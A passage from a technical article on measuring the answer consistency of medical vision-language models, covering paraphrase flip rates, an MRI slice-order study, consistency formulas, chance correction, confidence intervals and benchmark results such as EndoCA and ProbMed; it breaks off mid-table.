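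A flip rate can be calculated per question or per pair of an original question and one rewording. Sadanandan and Behzadan count a question as flipped if any of its rewordings changes the answer, so questions with more rewordings have more chances to flip. For MedGemma-4B, the rate was 12.4 percent with three rewordings, 15.1 percent with four and 18.2 percent with five. When they counted pairs instead, 4.8 percent flipped. If pairs flipped independently at that rate, r, the share of questions with at least one flip among k rewordings would be 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ, or 13.7 percent for three rewordings and 21.8 percent for five. The observed rates are lower because flips tend to cluster on the same questions.

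The public leaderboard, which saillab last updated on August 16, 2026, counts pairs. It covers 12,791 yes-or-no questions.

| Model | American | Spanish | Vietnamese | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 6.4% | 13.9% | 8.1% | 9.5% |
| CheXOne | 8.2% | 12.0% | 11.1% | 10.4% |
| MedGemma-4B | 8.3% | 13.4% | 15.3% | 12.3% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 7.4% | 17.8% | 0.8%* | 12.6% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 15.6% | 0.8%* | 11.6% | 13.6% |
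| RadFM | 13.7% | 32.8% | 54.7% | 33.7% |

*The model answered "yes" to more than 98 percent of the original questions, so the mean leaves this result out.

The two starred results show that a model can be stable without being useful. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan found that the models with the lowest flip rates were also the most likely to keep their answers when the image was removed.

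saillab tested general-purpose models on only the 500 hardest questions from each collection, so their rates are not comparable with those in the table. Kimi K3 changed its answer on 5.7 percent of pairs, GPT-5-mini on 5.9 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol on 9.7 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 11.1 percent. Claude Opus 5 changed 8.4 percent without reasoning and 9.5 percent with it. Kimi K3's narrow lead is not meaningful, given its missing replies and the size of the statistical uncertainty. Training can lower these rates too: in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), it reduced MedGemma-4B's flips from 14.6 to 4.4 percent of 158 questions.

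All these figures assume that the rewordings mean the same thing. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 500 of GPT-5-mini's judgments and agreed with 458, or 91.6 percent. Agreement between two language models is only modest evidence that a radiologist would agree, and the 8.4 percent on which they disagreed is as large as many of the flip rates. GPT-5-mini also helped select the questions on which it was later tested, which may favor it. On the leaderboard, saillab mentions a clinician audit of 1,200 pairs but does not give the results.

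Some of the paper's examples are doubtful. It treats "collapsed lung" as equivalent to pneumothorax and "lung collapse" as equivalent to atelectasis, but pneumothorax and atelectasis are different conditions. A model that detected atelectasis could reasonably answer "no" about a pneumothorax and "yes" about a collapsed lung.

The share of answers that change also depends on the type of rewording. Replacing a term with a synonym changed 6 to 8 percent of answers, and rearranging the sentence changed 10 to 15 percent. The highest rates, 25 to 35 percent, came from changes such as "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?" Some of these flips may be justified, since a radiograph can show a sign of pneumonia without establishing that the patient has it. For a contradiction test, clinicians should approve every rewording of the diagnosis question, as they do the rules.

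### The brain MRI study

In the brain scan study by Khoramfar and colleagues, half of the 90 patients had a glioblastoma and half had a metastasis, and pathology confirmed each diagnosis. The researchers gave the four models two types of scan from each patient: a T1-weighted scan taken after an injection of contrast dye, which highlights active tumor, and a T2-weighted scan, which is sensitive to water and shows swelling well. The models could answer "GBM", "MET" or "UNSURE", and the researchers set the temperature to zero.

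The flip rate counts every change from the model's original answer, whether or not that answer was right. The study also reported a conditional degradation rate, which is the share of initially correct diagnoses that became wrong or "UNSURE". The table gives both rates after reversing the slices and after swapping the order of the two diagnoses in the prompt.

| Model and scan | Original accuracy | Flips, slices reversed | Degraded, slices reversed | Flips, labels swapped | Degraded, labels swapped |
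|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, contrast | 80.0% | 11.1% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, T2 | 63.3% | 21.1% | 14.0% | 11.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.4, contrast | 72.2% | 5.6% | 3.1% | 5.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4, T2 | 52.2% | 14.4% | 6.4% | 11.1% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, contrast | 60.0% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 14.4% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, T2 | 45.6% | 16.7% | 9.8% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| MedGemma-27B, contrast | 63.6% | 23.9% | 26.8% | 59.1% | 44.6% |
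| MedGemma-27B, T2 | 47.8% | 48.9% | 39.5% | 67.8% | 55.8% |

MedGemma-27B was by far the least stable of the four models, although it was the only one adapted for medicine. Swapping the labels made more than half of its correct T2 diagnoses wrong, so its changes were not just random corrections of bad guesses. Reversing the T2 slices changed GPT-5.4's answer for 13 patients, but 10 of those changes were toward the correct diagnosis and 3 were away from it, which is why the two rates need to be read together.

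Rewording the prompt without changing the order of the labels changed 19.3 and 27.8 percent of MedGemma-27B's answers, and 3.3 to 11.1 percent of answers for the other three models. The researchers also moved the slices that showed the lesion to the beginning or end, and shuffled all the slices at random. Three different shuffles changed 3.3, 8.8 and 14.4 percent of Gemini-2.5-Pro's answers on contrast scans, so a single rearrangement gives only a rough estimate of stability.

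For GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B, the study varied the order of the labels in the instructions separately from their order in the required answer format. Each had an effect on its own, so a tester needs to vary both. On T2 scans, GPT-5.4 changed 14.4 percent of its answers when only the order in the instructions changed and 11.1 percent when only the order in the answer format changed.

The study does not report repeating any prompt unchanged. Temperature zero reduces random variation but may not eliminate it, particularly in models that run on a company's servers. Some of GPT-5.4's 5.6 percent (five patients) could therefore have come from asking again rather than from the new order. Random variation is a much less plausible explanation for MedGemma-27B's 67.8 percent.

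The answers to linked questions can be unstable too. When the order of the T2 slices was reversed, GPT-5.4 changed which side of the brain it said the lesion was on in 20.5 percent of cases, although the individual images had not been mirrored. MedGemma-27B's lists of slices showing the lesion matched the experts' lists about equally well on average before and after the label swap, even though most of its diagnoses changed. This suggests that the diagnosis can change while the reported evidence stays much the same, although individual lists may have changed without affecting the average.

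A smaller test on 100 other patients, with high-grade or low-grade gliomas, gave similar results. Reversing the slices changed 8 to 14 percent of GPT-5.4's diagnoses and 14 to 26 percent of Qwen3-VL-32B's.

The researchers also removed every slice that showed tumor or swelling. A neuroradiologist who reviewed 30 of the reduced scans answered "UNSURE" for all of them, but MedGemma-27B still gave a definite diagnosis for 76.1 percent of the contrast scans. GPT-5.4 did so for 26.7 percent, which fell to 20 percent when the researchers explicitly told it to choose "UNSURE" if the evidence was insufficient. The instruction barely changed how often it abstained on complete scans. Testers should therefore give the same abstention instructions with every question, or a difference between two answers may reflect a difference in those instructions.

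### Separating an unstable diagnosis from a broken link

A tester can separate the two problems by asking the diagnosis question and the linked question repeatedly, in separate sessions. On the macular edema scale from the previous section, "grade 0" is equivalent to a "no" to "Are there any hard exudates in this image?" For one image, let p be the probability that the model gives grade 0, and q the probability that it answers "no" about exudates.

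If the answers are independent, the chance of a contradiction is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The model can also disagree with itself when the tester asks the same question twice. The chance is 2p(1 − p) for whether the grade is 0, and 2q(1 − q) for the exudates. Subtracting the average of these two from the contradiction rate leaves:

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

The remainder is zero when p and q, the probabilities of the two equivalent answers, are equal. For example, if both are 0.7, the model contradicts itself 42 percent of the time, but it also disagrees with itself 42 percent of the time when either question is repeated, so instability explains all of the contradictions. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, the contradiction rate is 74 percent and the average repeat disagreement is 25 percent. The remaining 49 percentage points arise because the model reads the image systematically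 differently depending on which question it is asked.

The tester can estimate the remainder without knowing p or q by asking each question twice for every image and averaging the disagreements across images. Identical repeats are of little use at temperature zero, so the tester can draw approved rewordings at random instead. The measured instability then includes sensitivity to wording.

This subtraction works only for equivalent statements. For a one-way implication, the tester can estimate the probability of each answer from the repeats and check that the diagnosis is no more probable than the finding. If a model reports atelectasis in both lungs in 80 percent of sessions but atelectasis in the left lung in only 30 percent, random variation alone is unlikely to explain the inconsistency, provided there are enough repeats.

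A simpler approach is to report contradictions separately for images on which both answers stayed the same across all repeats. This is easier to explain to clinicians, but a few repeats can miss a lot of instability. A model that gives a particular diagnosis 80 percent of the time has about a one in three chance of giving it five times in a row. The stable images may also be the easier ones, so the tester should report how many were left out.

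If a contradiction persists through the repeats, the tester can ask about the rule without an image: "On this scale, can an eye with grade 0 have hard exudates?" A wrong answer suggests the model does not know the definition, while a correct answer suggests it knows the definition but does not apply it when it reads the image.

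## Computing a consistency score

Published studies use several formulas to turn a model's answers into a consistency score, and the same answers can get very different scores depending on the formula. The formulas differ in which images they count and in whether they compare an answer with its reference label or with the model's other answers.

### An example with 100 images

Suppose a tester shows a model 100 retinal photographs and asks two yes-or-no questions about each: "Is this eye healthy?" and "Are there any hard exudates in this image?" "Healthy" means grade 0 on the three-grade macular edema scale, so an eye is healthy exactly when it has no hard exudates. According to the reference labels, 65 of the eyes are healthy. The table shows the number of images with each combination of right and wrong answers.

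| | Exudate answer right | Exudate answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right | 60 | 15 |
| Diagnosis wrong | 10 | 15 |

Because the questions are equivalent and each has only two possible answers, the model's answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, and contradict each other if only one is right. The model has therefore contradicted itself on 25 images (15 + 10).

### Scores based on reference labels

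The model diagnoses 75 of the 100 images correctly, so its diagnosis accuracy is 75 percent. Its joint accuracy, the share of images on which the diagnosis and every linked answer match the reference labels, is 60 percent.

C1 is the share of linked answers that are right when the diagnosis is right. In the example it is 60 out of 75, or 80 percent. Selvaraju and colleagues used this ratio for everyday photographs and called it "consistency", as did *SOrT-ing VQA Models* (2020). Tascon-Morales and colleagues labeled it C1 in their 2022 study and also reported C2, the share of diagnoses that are right when all the linked answers are right. In the example C2 is 60 out of 70, or 85.7 percent. The gap can be just as large in practice, as with one of the 2022 study's baseline models, which scored 89.2 percent on C1 and 96.9 percent on C2.

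EndoCA, the endoscopy benchmark by Liu and colleagues, measures complex-atomic inconsistency, the share of correct main answers that come with at least one wrong linked answer. In the example, this is 15 out of 75, or 20 percent.

Suppose each image has several linked questions. For main question i, let Mᵢ be 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. Let mᵢ be the number of questions linked to it, and rᵢ the number of those the model answers correctly. Let Aᵢ be 1 if rᵢ = mᵢ and 0 if not. N is the number of main questions, and Σ means the sum over all of them.

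- Joint accuracy = Σ MᵢAᵢ / N
- C1 = Σ Mᵢrᵢ / Σ Mᵢmᵢ
- C2 = Σ MᵢAᵢ / Σ Aᵢ
- Complex-atomic inconsistency = Σ Mᵢ(1 − Aᵢ) / Σ Mᵢ

The last three are undefined when their denominators are zero, as C1 is for a model that gets every diagnosis wrong.

Joint accuracy and complex-atomic inconsistency are closely related. A right main answer comes either with all its linked answers right or with at least one wrong, so Σ MᵢAᵢ = Σ Mᵢ − Σ Mᵢ(1 − Aᵢ). Dividing both sides by N gives:

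joint accuracy = main accuracy × (1 − complex-atomic inconsistency)

In the example, 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. Likewise, the main accuracy of 60.8 percent and inconsistency of 22.1 percent that EndoCA reports for GPT-5.5 give its reported joint accuracy of 47.4 percent. Any two of these figures determine the third, so a paper that reports all three provides only two independent results.

### The contradiction rate

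The contradiction rate uses only the model's own answers and the consistency rules:

contradiction rate = answer sets that break at least one rule / testable answer sets

In the example, the rate is 25 out of 100, or 25 percent. An answer set is testable if its answers are readable and at least one possible linked answer would have contradicted the stated diagnosis. For instance, a stated grade 1 is not testable if the only linked question is about a region near the edge of the retina, and including the image would only lower the rate. The number of testable sets depends on the diagnoses a model gives, so it has to be reported for each model.

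In their 2023 paper, Tascon-Morales and colleagues used a similar formula. They took the annotated answers for each image and listed every implication between them. A model breaks an implication if it gives the first answer but not the second. The score is:

consistency = 1 − broken implications / all implications

This score differs from one minus the contradiction rate in two ways. First, it counts an equivalence as two implications, one in each direction. The 100 images therefore have 200 implications, and each of the 25 contradictions breaks only one, so the score is 1 − 25/200, or 87.5 percent. A model that contradicted itself on every image would still score 50 percent.

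The other is that the implications link reference answers, so labels affect the score even though the paper's definition of inconsistency does not depend on them. Suppose an eye is healthy, but the model gives grade 2, answers "yes" to exudates in the image and "no" to exudates in the macula. Grade 2 requires exudates in the macula, so the model has contradicted itself, but the formula does not count this. The only answer that matches the reference is "no exudates in the macula", and it implies neither "grade 0" nor "no exudates in the image", so the model breaks no implication. To catch such cases, the tester has to apply the rules to the grade the model stated.

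The 2023 paper reports a consistency of 94.20 percent for the 2022 method on the macular edema questions. This is exactly the method's C1 in the 2022 study, and the accuracies match too. Since C1 and the 2023 formula have different denominators, the 2023 figure may be the old C1 rather than a score computed with the new formula.

### A model that always answers "healthy"

The table also includes scores for a model that, like the one described earlier, answers "healthy" and "no exudates" for every photograph and therefore never contradicts itself.

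| Score | Model in the example | Always "healthy" and "no exudates" |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis accuracy | 75% | 65% |
| Joint accuracy | 60% | 65% |
| C1 | 80% | 100% |
| C2 | 85.7% | 100% |
| Complex-atomic inconsistency | 20% | 0% |
| Consistency, 2023 formula | 87.5% | 100% |
| Contradiction rate | 25% | 0% |

The model that ignores the photographs does better on every measure except diagnosis accuracy. Its joint accuracy is high only because most of the eyes are healthy, and would fall to 50 percent if only half were healthy.

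This kind of habit raises the score less when the reference answers are balanced, so Selvaraju and colleagues also calculated C1 on a balanced version of their sub-questions. Training the Pythia model on sub-questions raised its C1 from 71.7 to 76.2 percent on the original set but lowered it from 75.7 to 74.6 percent on the balanced set. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from learning which answers were common. A model that always gives the same answers still has a contradiction rate of zero on a balanced set.

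### What each score misses

C1 and complex-atomic inconsistency cover only images with a correct diagnosis, so they miss the example's 10 contradictions in which only the exudate answer was correct.

A model can also improve on these two scores by getting more diagnoses wrong. If it had misdiagnosed the 15 eyes for which it got only the diagnosis right, C1 would have risen from 80 to 100 percent, and diagnosis accuracy would have fallen from 75 to 60 percent. Tascon-Morales and colleagues recognized this risk and pointed out that their method had increased accuracy as well as consistency.

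The same problem affects comparisons between models. On EndoCA's main suite, Qwen3-VL-8B had an inconsistency of 13.7 percent, compared with 25.1 percent for a version of MedGemma-4B adapted to endoscopy. Each figure covers only the main questions that model answered correctly, which were 55.1 percent of them for Qwen and 74.5 percent for MedGemma. MedGemma's additional correct answers may have been on harder images. Its joint accuracy was higher, at 55.8 percent compared with 47.6 percent for Qwen.

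C2 excludes images where the linked answer is wrong, so it misses the 15 contradictions in which only the diagnosis is right. Joint accuracy covers every image but counts all failures the same way. Of the 40 failures in the example, 25 are contradictions and 15 are pairs of wrong answers that agree.

Label-based scores can also fall when a model breaks no rule, for example when it correctly gives grade 1 but misses an exudate in one outer region.

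The contradiction rate has the opposite weakness, because it counts the 15 pairs of wrong answers as successes. When Tascon-Morales and colleagues reversed the second answer in each inconsistent pair from a model for everyday photographs, consistency rose from 76.2 to 87.6 percent, but accuracy fell from 75.1 to 65.8 percent.

When a question has more than two possible answers, a tester needs to keep the model's actual answers, because a table of which were right and wrong is not enough to identify contradictions. For example, if a model gives a healthy eye grade 1 and reports exudates in the macula, both answers are wrong, but they also contradict each other.

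### The number of linked questions

C1 counts linked answers, while complex-atomic inconsistency counts main questions. Suppose a model diagnoses 10 images correctly, answers three linked questions about each, and gets three of those 30 answers wrong. C1 is 27 out of 30, or 90 percent, however the errors are distributed. Complex-atomic inconsistency is 1 out of 10, or 10 percent, if all three errors concern the same image, but 30 percent if they concern three different images.

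Inconsistency also tends to rise with the number of linked questions. If a model gets each linked answer right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, its inconsistency is 10 percent with one linked question, 19 percent with two and 27 percent with three, while C1 stays at 90 percent. C2 may rise as questions are added, because the images on which the model gets everything right are likely to be the easy ones.

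Having more linked answers also affects the contradiction rate because more pairs of answers can conflict. A diagnosis and three linked answers form six pairs, including pairs of linked answers such as "no exudates in the image" and "exudates in the macula".

Benchmarks differ in how many linked questions they ask per main question. The test set in the 2022 study had about 4.6 linked questions for each grade question, while EndoCA's main suite averages 1.3. To study the effect of this number, Liu and colleagues also built a second suite of 6,000 main questions, 900 of which have three linked questions. Testers can make comparisons fairer by reporting results separately for each number of linked questions and each consistency rule.

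In C1, an image with five linked questions counts five times as much as an image with one. A tester who wants each image to count equally can first calculate the share of linked questions answered correctly for each image, then average those shares.

### Correcting for chance

Two unrelated answers would still agree some of the time. In the example, the model is right on 75 percent of diagnoses and 70 percent of exudate questions. If the errors were independent, both answers would be right on 52.5 percent of images (0.75 × 0.70) and both wrong on 7.5 percent (0.25 × 0.30). The answers would therefore agree on 60 percent of images, compared with the 75 percent observed.

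Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, shows how far the observed agreement exceeds the expected agreement, as a share of the largest possible excess:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) applied kappa to right and wrong answers to see whether neural networks and people make mistakes on the same images, and called the result "error consistency".

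*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that this measure is undefined when there are no errors and cannot be high when the two accuracies are very different. Even the five-point difference in the example limits agreement to 95 percent and kappa to 0.875.

A tester can calculate the expected agreement from how often the model gives each answer, without needing reference labels. Suppose the model in the example answered "healthy" for 60 images and "no exudates" for 65. If the two answers were unrelated, they would agree on 53 percent of images (0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35), so kappa would be 0.47.

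A simpler method sets the chance level from the number of answer options. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) used it on ten language models in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*. Each model produced something to a specification, such as a valid example of a concept, and then judged whether its output met that specification. The chance level was one-half for yes-or-no judgments and one-quarter or one-fifth for multiple-choice questions. In one test, on correct answers with incomplete explanations, the models were consistent 46 percent of the time. After correction for chance, the score was −0.08, slightly worse than guessing.

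The table applies all three methods to the two models from the retinal example.

| Basis for expected agreement | Expected agreement, example | Corrected score, example | Corrected score, always "healthy" and "no exudates" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answer options | 50% | 0.50 | 1 |
| How often the model gives each answer | 53% | 0.47 | Undefined |
| Accuracy on each question | 60% | 0.375 | 1 |

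Every method except the one based on answer frequencies gives a perfect score to the model that never changes its answer. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge a related limitation of their tests, which do not fully separate consistency from a tendency to answer "yes".

Accounting for answer frequencies also helps in scoring models that nearly always give the same answers. Suppose a model answers "healthy" and "no exudates" for 90 images, "diseased" and "no exudates" for 5, and "healthy" and "exudates" for 5. Its contradiction rate is only 10 percent, but it answered "no exudates" every time it answered "diseased". Unrelated answers with the same frequencies would agree on 90.5 percent of images, so kappa is slightly below zero.

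When one answer is very common, a few cases can change kappa a lot. *Assessing diagnostic performance of multimodal AI and human experts* tested AI systems twice on 120 dental imaging cases and calculated kappa from whether each answer was right. ChatGPT scored 0.937 and Manus 0.787. The published totals are consistent with ChatGPT switching between right and wrong in one case and Manus in three, which would give Manus a raw agreement of 97.5 percent. Scoring answers only as right or wrong also misses changes from one wrong diagnosis to another.

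Kappa values cannot be compared directly with other chance-corrected coefficients. The review *Multimodal large language models for oral lesion diagnosis* describes one study of repeated diagnoses that reported a kappa of about 0.53 and another that reported a Gwet's AC of 0.834. Because Gwet's AC estimates chance agreement differently, we cannot tell from these scores which model was more stable.

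Chance correction estimates how often unrelated answers would agree across the whole set. It does not measure how much the answers about one image vary, so the repeated questions described in the previous section are still needed.

### Unreadable answers

Because EndoCA counts unreadable answers as wrong, an unreadable linked answer adds to the inconsistency figure whenever the main answer is right.

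Suppose the exudate answer was unreadable on 5 of the 15 images where only the diagnosis was right. Counting those answers as wrong gives an inconsistency of 20 percent (15 out of 75), while excluding them gives 14.3 percent (10 out of 70). Excluding them also lowers the contradiction rate from 25 percent to 21.1 percent (20 out of 95), because an unreadable answer does not count as a contradiction.

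Mancoridis and Hitzig excluded tests when the model refused to write the requested explanation or had answered the original multiple-choice question incorrectly. They reported how often each happened and warned that their scores apply only to the remaining tests.

Reporting a score both with abstentions counted as wrong and with them excluded shows how much that choice matters. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) did this for diagnoses based on written questions, calculating accuracy for all 1,034 cases and for the 999 its system answered.

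The rule for reading free text can matter even more. *RAG-TRACE* (Irankhah, Salehzehi and Hosseini, 2026) measured how often AI-written reports on heart tracings included a diagnosis absent from the reference labels. For the same set of GPT-4.1-mini reports, the rate was 7.5 percent with a prepared list of phrases and 19.8 percent with a broader rule that counted any labeled diagnosis the text did not negate. In an audit, the phrase list recognized only 3 of 15 ordinary diagnosis sentences.

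### Confidence intervals

A score from 100 images is only an estimate of how the model would do on similar images. The tester can measure the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which creates many new samples from the original one:

1. Draw 100 images at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keep all the questions and answers for each image together.
2. Calculate the score again, including its denominator.
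3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the 95 percent interval.

For the contradiction rate of 25 percent, the interval is about 17 to 34 percent.

Resampling individual questions instead of images would usually make the confidence interval too narrow, because answers about the same image tend to be right or wrong together. With five answers per image and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the correct interval for accuracy is about 1.7 times as wide as one that treats the answers as independent. If patients contribute several images, such as photographs of both eyes, the tester should resample patients. Irankhah and colleagues resampled their 1,083 patients 10,000 times.

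EndoCA also needs resampling by image. Its 12,000 main questions come from a dataset of only about 6,500 images, so many questions must share an image. Liu and colleagues do not give confidence intervals, which are needed even with this many questions.

To compare two models, the tester should use the same resampled images for both and calculate the difference between their scores for each resample. The models may perform differently even if their separate confidence intervals overlap.

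Some published ranges show how much a score varies when the model is retrained, not how much it might change with new patients. For example, the 94.20 percent in the 2023 paper has a range of plus or minus 2.15 points, based on ten networks trained from different random starting points.

### Other meanings of "diagnostic consistency"

Irankhah and colleagues define "diagnostic consistency" as the share of reports with at least one diagnosis that the reference labels do not support, so a higher value is worse. Despite the name, the measure does not compare a report with the model's other answers. Missed diagnoses do not affect the score.

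*MetaDent* (2026), a benchmark of dental photographs, uses the same term for whether a caption correctly identifies the main findings and their location. A language model judges this by comparing the caption with reference annotations, so this score also measures correctness.

*The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* (2025) uses "consistency" to mean stability. It presented each of 52 written cases in four versions, three times per version, and counted a case as consistent only if all 12 diagnoses were clinically equivalent. This score requires no reference label, but it also doesn't test whether answers to linked questions agree. A model could therefore give the same diagnosis 12 times and still contradict it when asked about a finding.

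A "diagnostic consistency" score of 90 percent would therefore be alarming under the heart-tracing definition and good under the other two. None of the three measures whether a model's diagnosis fits its answers to linked questions.

### What a report should state

At a minimum, a report of a consistency score should include:

- which answers the score compares, the consistency rules, and whether reference labels affect the result
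- the formula, with the numerator and denominator as counts
- the accuracy of the main answers and of the linked answers, if reference labels exist
- the number of linked questions per image, and whether the score counts answers or images
- the number of unreadable answers and abstentions, and how the score treats them
- how often the model gave each answer, and the agreement expected by chance
- a 95 percent confidence interval, and whether the resampling drew images or patients

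For the 100 photographs, the result could read: "The model contradicted itself on 25 of 100 images (95 percent interval 17 to 34 percent, from resampling images). We asked one linked question per image, all answers were readable, and the rate does not use reference labels. The model answered 'healthy' for 60 images and 'no exudates' for 65. If the two answers were unrelated, these frequencies would produce conflicts on 47 percent of images. The model got 75 percent of diagnoses and 70 percent of exudate questions right, and it got both right on 60 percent of images."

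## What tests with linked questions have found

Only a few studies have tested large vision-language models with linked questions about medical images. Most of the questions concern objects, counts or single findings rather than diagnoses, and some of the scores cannot detect contradictions.

### EndoCA: endoscopy questions asked whole and in parts

Liu and colleagues sent the model each of EndoCA's main and linked questions in a separate request that included the image and an instruction to answer concisely, but none of the model's earlier answers. A fixed program, not a language model, scored the replies. It converted each reply to a standard form, such as "yes", a whole number or a set of labels, and marked a main answer right only if every part matched the annotation.

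Because of this rule, most of the errors counted in EndoCA's inconsistency score are also contradictions. A correct main answer commits the model to the right answer for every part, so a wrong answer to a linked question usually contradicts it. Unreadable replies are an exception, and incomplete lists may be another. For example, the annotated location of one instrument is "center-right; upper-right". A model that answers only "center-right" has omitted "upper-right" but has not clearly denied it.

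The table shows accuracy on the main and linked questions. It also shows inconsistency, the share of correct main answers that come with at least one wrong linked answer. "FT" marks a version adapted to endoscopy.

| Model | Main suite: main accuracy | Main suite: linked accuracy | Main suite: inconsistency | Second suite: main accuracy | Second suite: linked accuracy | Second suite: inconsistency |
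|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.9% | 76.1% | 12.5% | 54.2% | 56.6% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.1% | 67.3% | 13.7% | 50.3% | 66.0% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.8% | 63.0% | 22.1% | 55.2% | 61.0% | 24.4% |
| MedGemma-4B-FT | 74.5% | 73.0% | 25.1% | 70.4% | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| Lingshu-7B | 51.6% | 53.7% | 28.6% | 46.3% | 54.1% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.1% | 55.5% | 29.8% | 48.1% | 55.0% | 31.4% |
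| InternVL2.5-8B | 51.4% | 44.0% | 38.7% | 46.1% | 43.6% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-FT | 72.1% | 59.3% | 42.4% | 70.5% | 58.0% | 47.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 34.8% | 36.9% | 43.3% | 30.1% | 35.8% | 44.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 35.4% | 29.1% | 51.8% | 32.1% | 28.4% | 54.0% |
| LLaVA-Med | 28.7% | 17.0% | 83.0% | 22.6% | 15.3% | 83.1% |

Accuracy on the main questions predicts inconsistency poorly. On the main suite, the two adapted models had similar accuracy (74.5 and 72.1 percent) but inconsistencies of 25.1 and 42.4 percent. On the second suite, their accuracies were almost identical, and the gap in inconsistency was even wider. Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small open model, was less inconsistent than GPT-5.5 on both suites, although it got fewer main questions right.

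Going by the published totals, 3,600 of the second suite's main questions have one part, 1,500 have two and 900 have three. Inconsistency rose by 0.1 to 5.4 percentage points for ten of the models, as expected with more parts per question. It rose by 21 points for Claude Opus 4.7, which moved from the lowest inconsistency to the sixth lowest.

The extra parts probably do not explain that jump. Opus's accuracy on the linked questions fell from 76.1 to 56.6 percent, while no other model's changed by more than two points. Each linked question is a separate request, so it should be no harder when the main question has more parts. Liu and colleagues do not explain the drop, but a technical fault may have caused it. They ran Opus at its highest reasoning setting with a limit of 80 tokens (the word fragments a language model generates). If the reasoning sometimes counted toward that limit, some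 replies could have been cut short or left empty, and the program marks empty replies as wrong. A change in the mix of questions may instead have affected only Opus, though this seems less likely. Until someone repeats the test, neither 12.5 nor 33.5 percent is a reliable estimate for this model.

Five models unexpectedly did better on the main questions of the main suite than on the linked ones, even though a main answer has to be right about every part. Some linked questions may be harder to answer in the expected form, such as one that asks which instruments are present and adds "Check all that are present." The wording of some main questions may also hint at the answer. LLaVA-Med's 83 percent may therefore partly reflect how it responds to different types of question, rather than conflicting readings of the image.

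EndoCA has two larger limitations as a test of diagnostic consistency. First, its questions cover polyp counts, anatomical landmarks, instruments and image artifacts such as colored boxes, and a model that contradicts itself about a box on the screen may still be consistent about a disease, or vice versa. Second, 69 percent of the main suite's questions have only one part, so the score largely reflects sensitivity to rewording. Liu and colleagues ran the models with random sampling turned off or at temperature zero and do not report repeating any question, so it is not known how much of the inconsistency comes from answers that change when the same question is repeated.

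### ProbMed: present and absent findings

Yan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Random?*, tested 12 models with pairs of yes-or-no questions. One question in each pair is about something in the image, and the other is about a randomly chosen alternative that is not in the image. For example, a brain scan with a lesion in the right temporal lobe is paired with the questions "Is an expansive lesion present?" and "Is leptomeningeal and gyral calcification present?" (calcium deposits on the brain's surface). A model gets credit only if it answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second.

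The benchmark, ProbMed, has 57,132 questions about 6,303 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Two medical experts checked 1,090 of the question-answer pairs and found 97.8 percent correct. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

| Model | Average accuracy on single questions | Both questions right | Both right, conditions and findings | Both right, positions |
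|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.3% | 55.6% | 29.3% | 24.1% |
| GPT-4V | 75.7% | 55.3% | 35.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 75.1% | 55.1% | 27.9% | 18.4% |
| LLaVA-Med-v1.5 | 68.4% | 40.2% | 21.9% | 11.7% |
| CheXagent | 58.7% | 30.6% | 28.5% | 7.5% |
| LLaVA-v1 | 55.8% | 19.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The paper puts random guessing at 35.7 percent for conditions and findings and 36.5 percent for positions, and every model scored below both figures. A model can score below chance by giving the same answer to both questions in a pair. If it always answers "yes", it gets half of the individual questions right but none of the pairs, and LLaVA-v1 probably did something close to this.

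Some drop from single to paired accuracy is inevitable. If a model is right 76.3 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get both questions right only 58.2 percent of the time (0.763²). GPT-4o's paired accuracy of 55.6 percent is slightly lower. The calculation is rough because accuracy varied widely between types of question, but it shows that a 20-point drop alone is not evidence of inconsistency.

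A model that fails a pair usually hasn't contradicted itself. A brain can have both a lesion and calcification, so answering "yes" to both questions is wrong for this scan but not contradictory. Two "yes" answers do contradict each other when the questions ask about the type of scan, because an image cannot be both a CT scan and an MRI scan. Yan and colleagues' score combines that error with answering "no" to both, which is not a contradiction because the image could be an X-ray.

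ProbMed could still be used to measure contradictions, because it asks about the same image at several levels of detail. A lesion in the right temporal lobe implies that the brain is abnormal, so a tester could count how often a model reports the lesion but answers "no" when asked whether the scan shows any abnormality. Yan and colleagues instead measured accuracy on the harder questions only for images where GPT-4V or Gemini Pro had answered the easier ones correctly. This filter removes many of the conflicts that a contradiction test would count.

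### Thinking modes and repeated answers

*Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a "consistency" score for two models that can reason at length before answering. The score compares repeated answers to the same question, not answers to linked questions. The researchers asked each of 1,192 yes-or-no questions about radiology images three times at a temperature of 0.8, and counted a question as consistent if all three answers were identical.

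| Model | Thinking | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Off | 87.1% | 72.1% |
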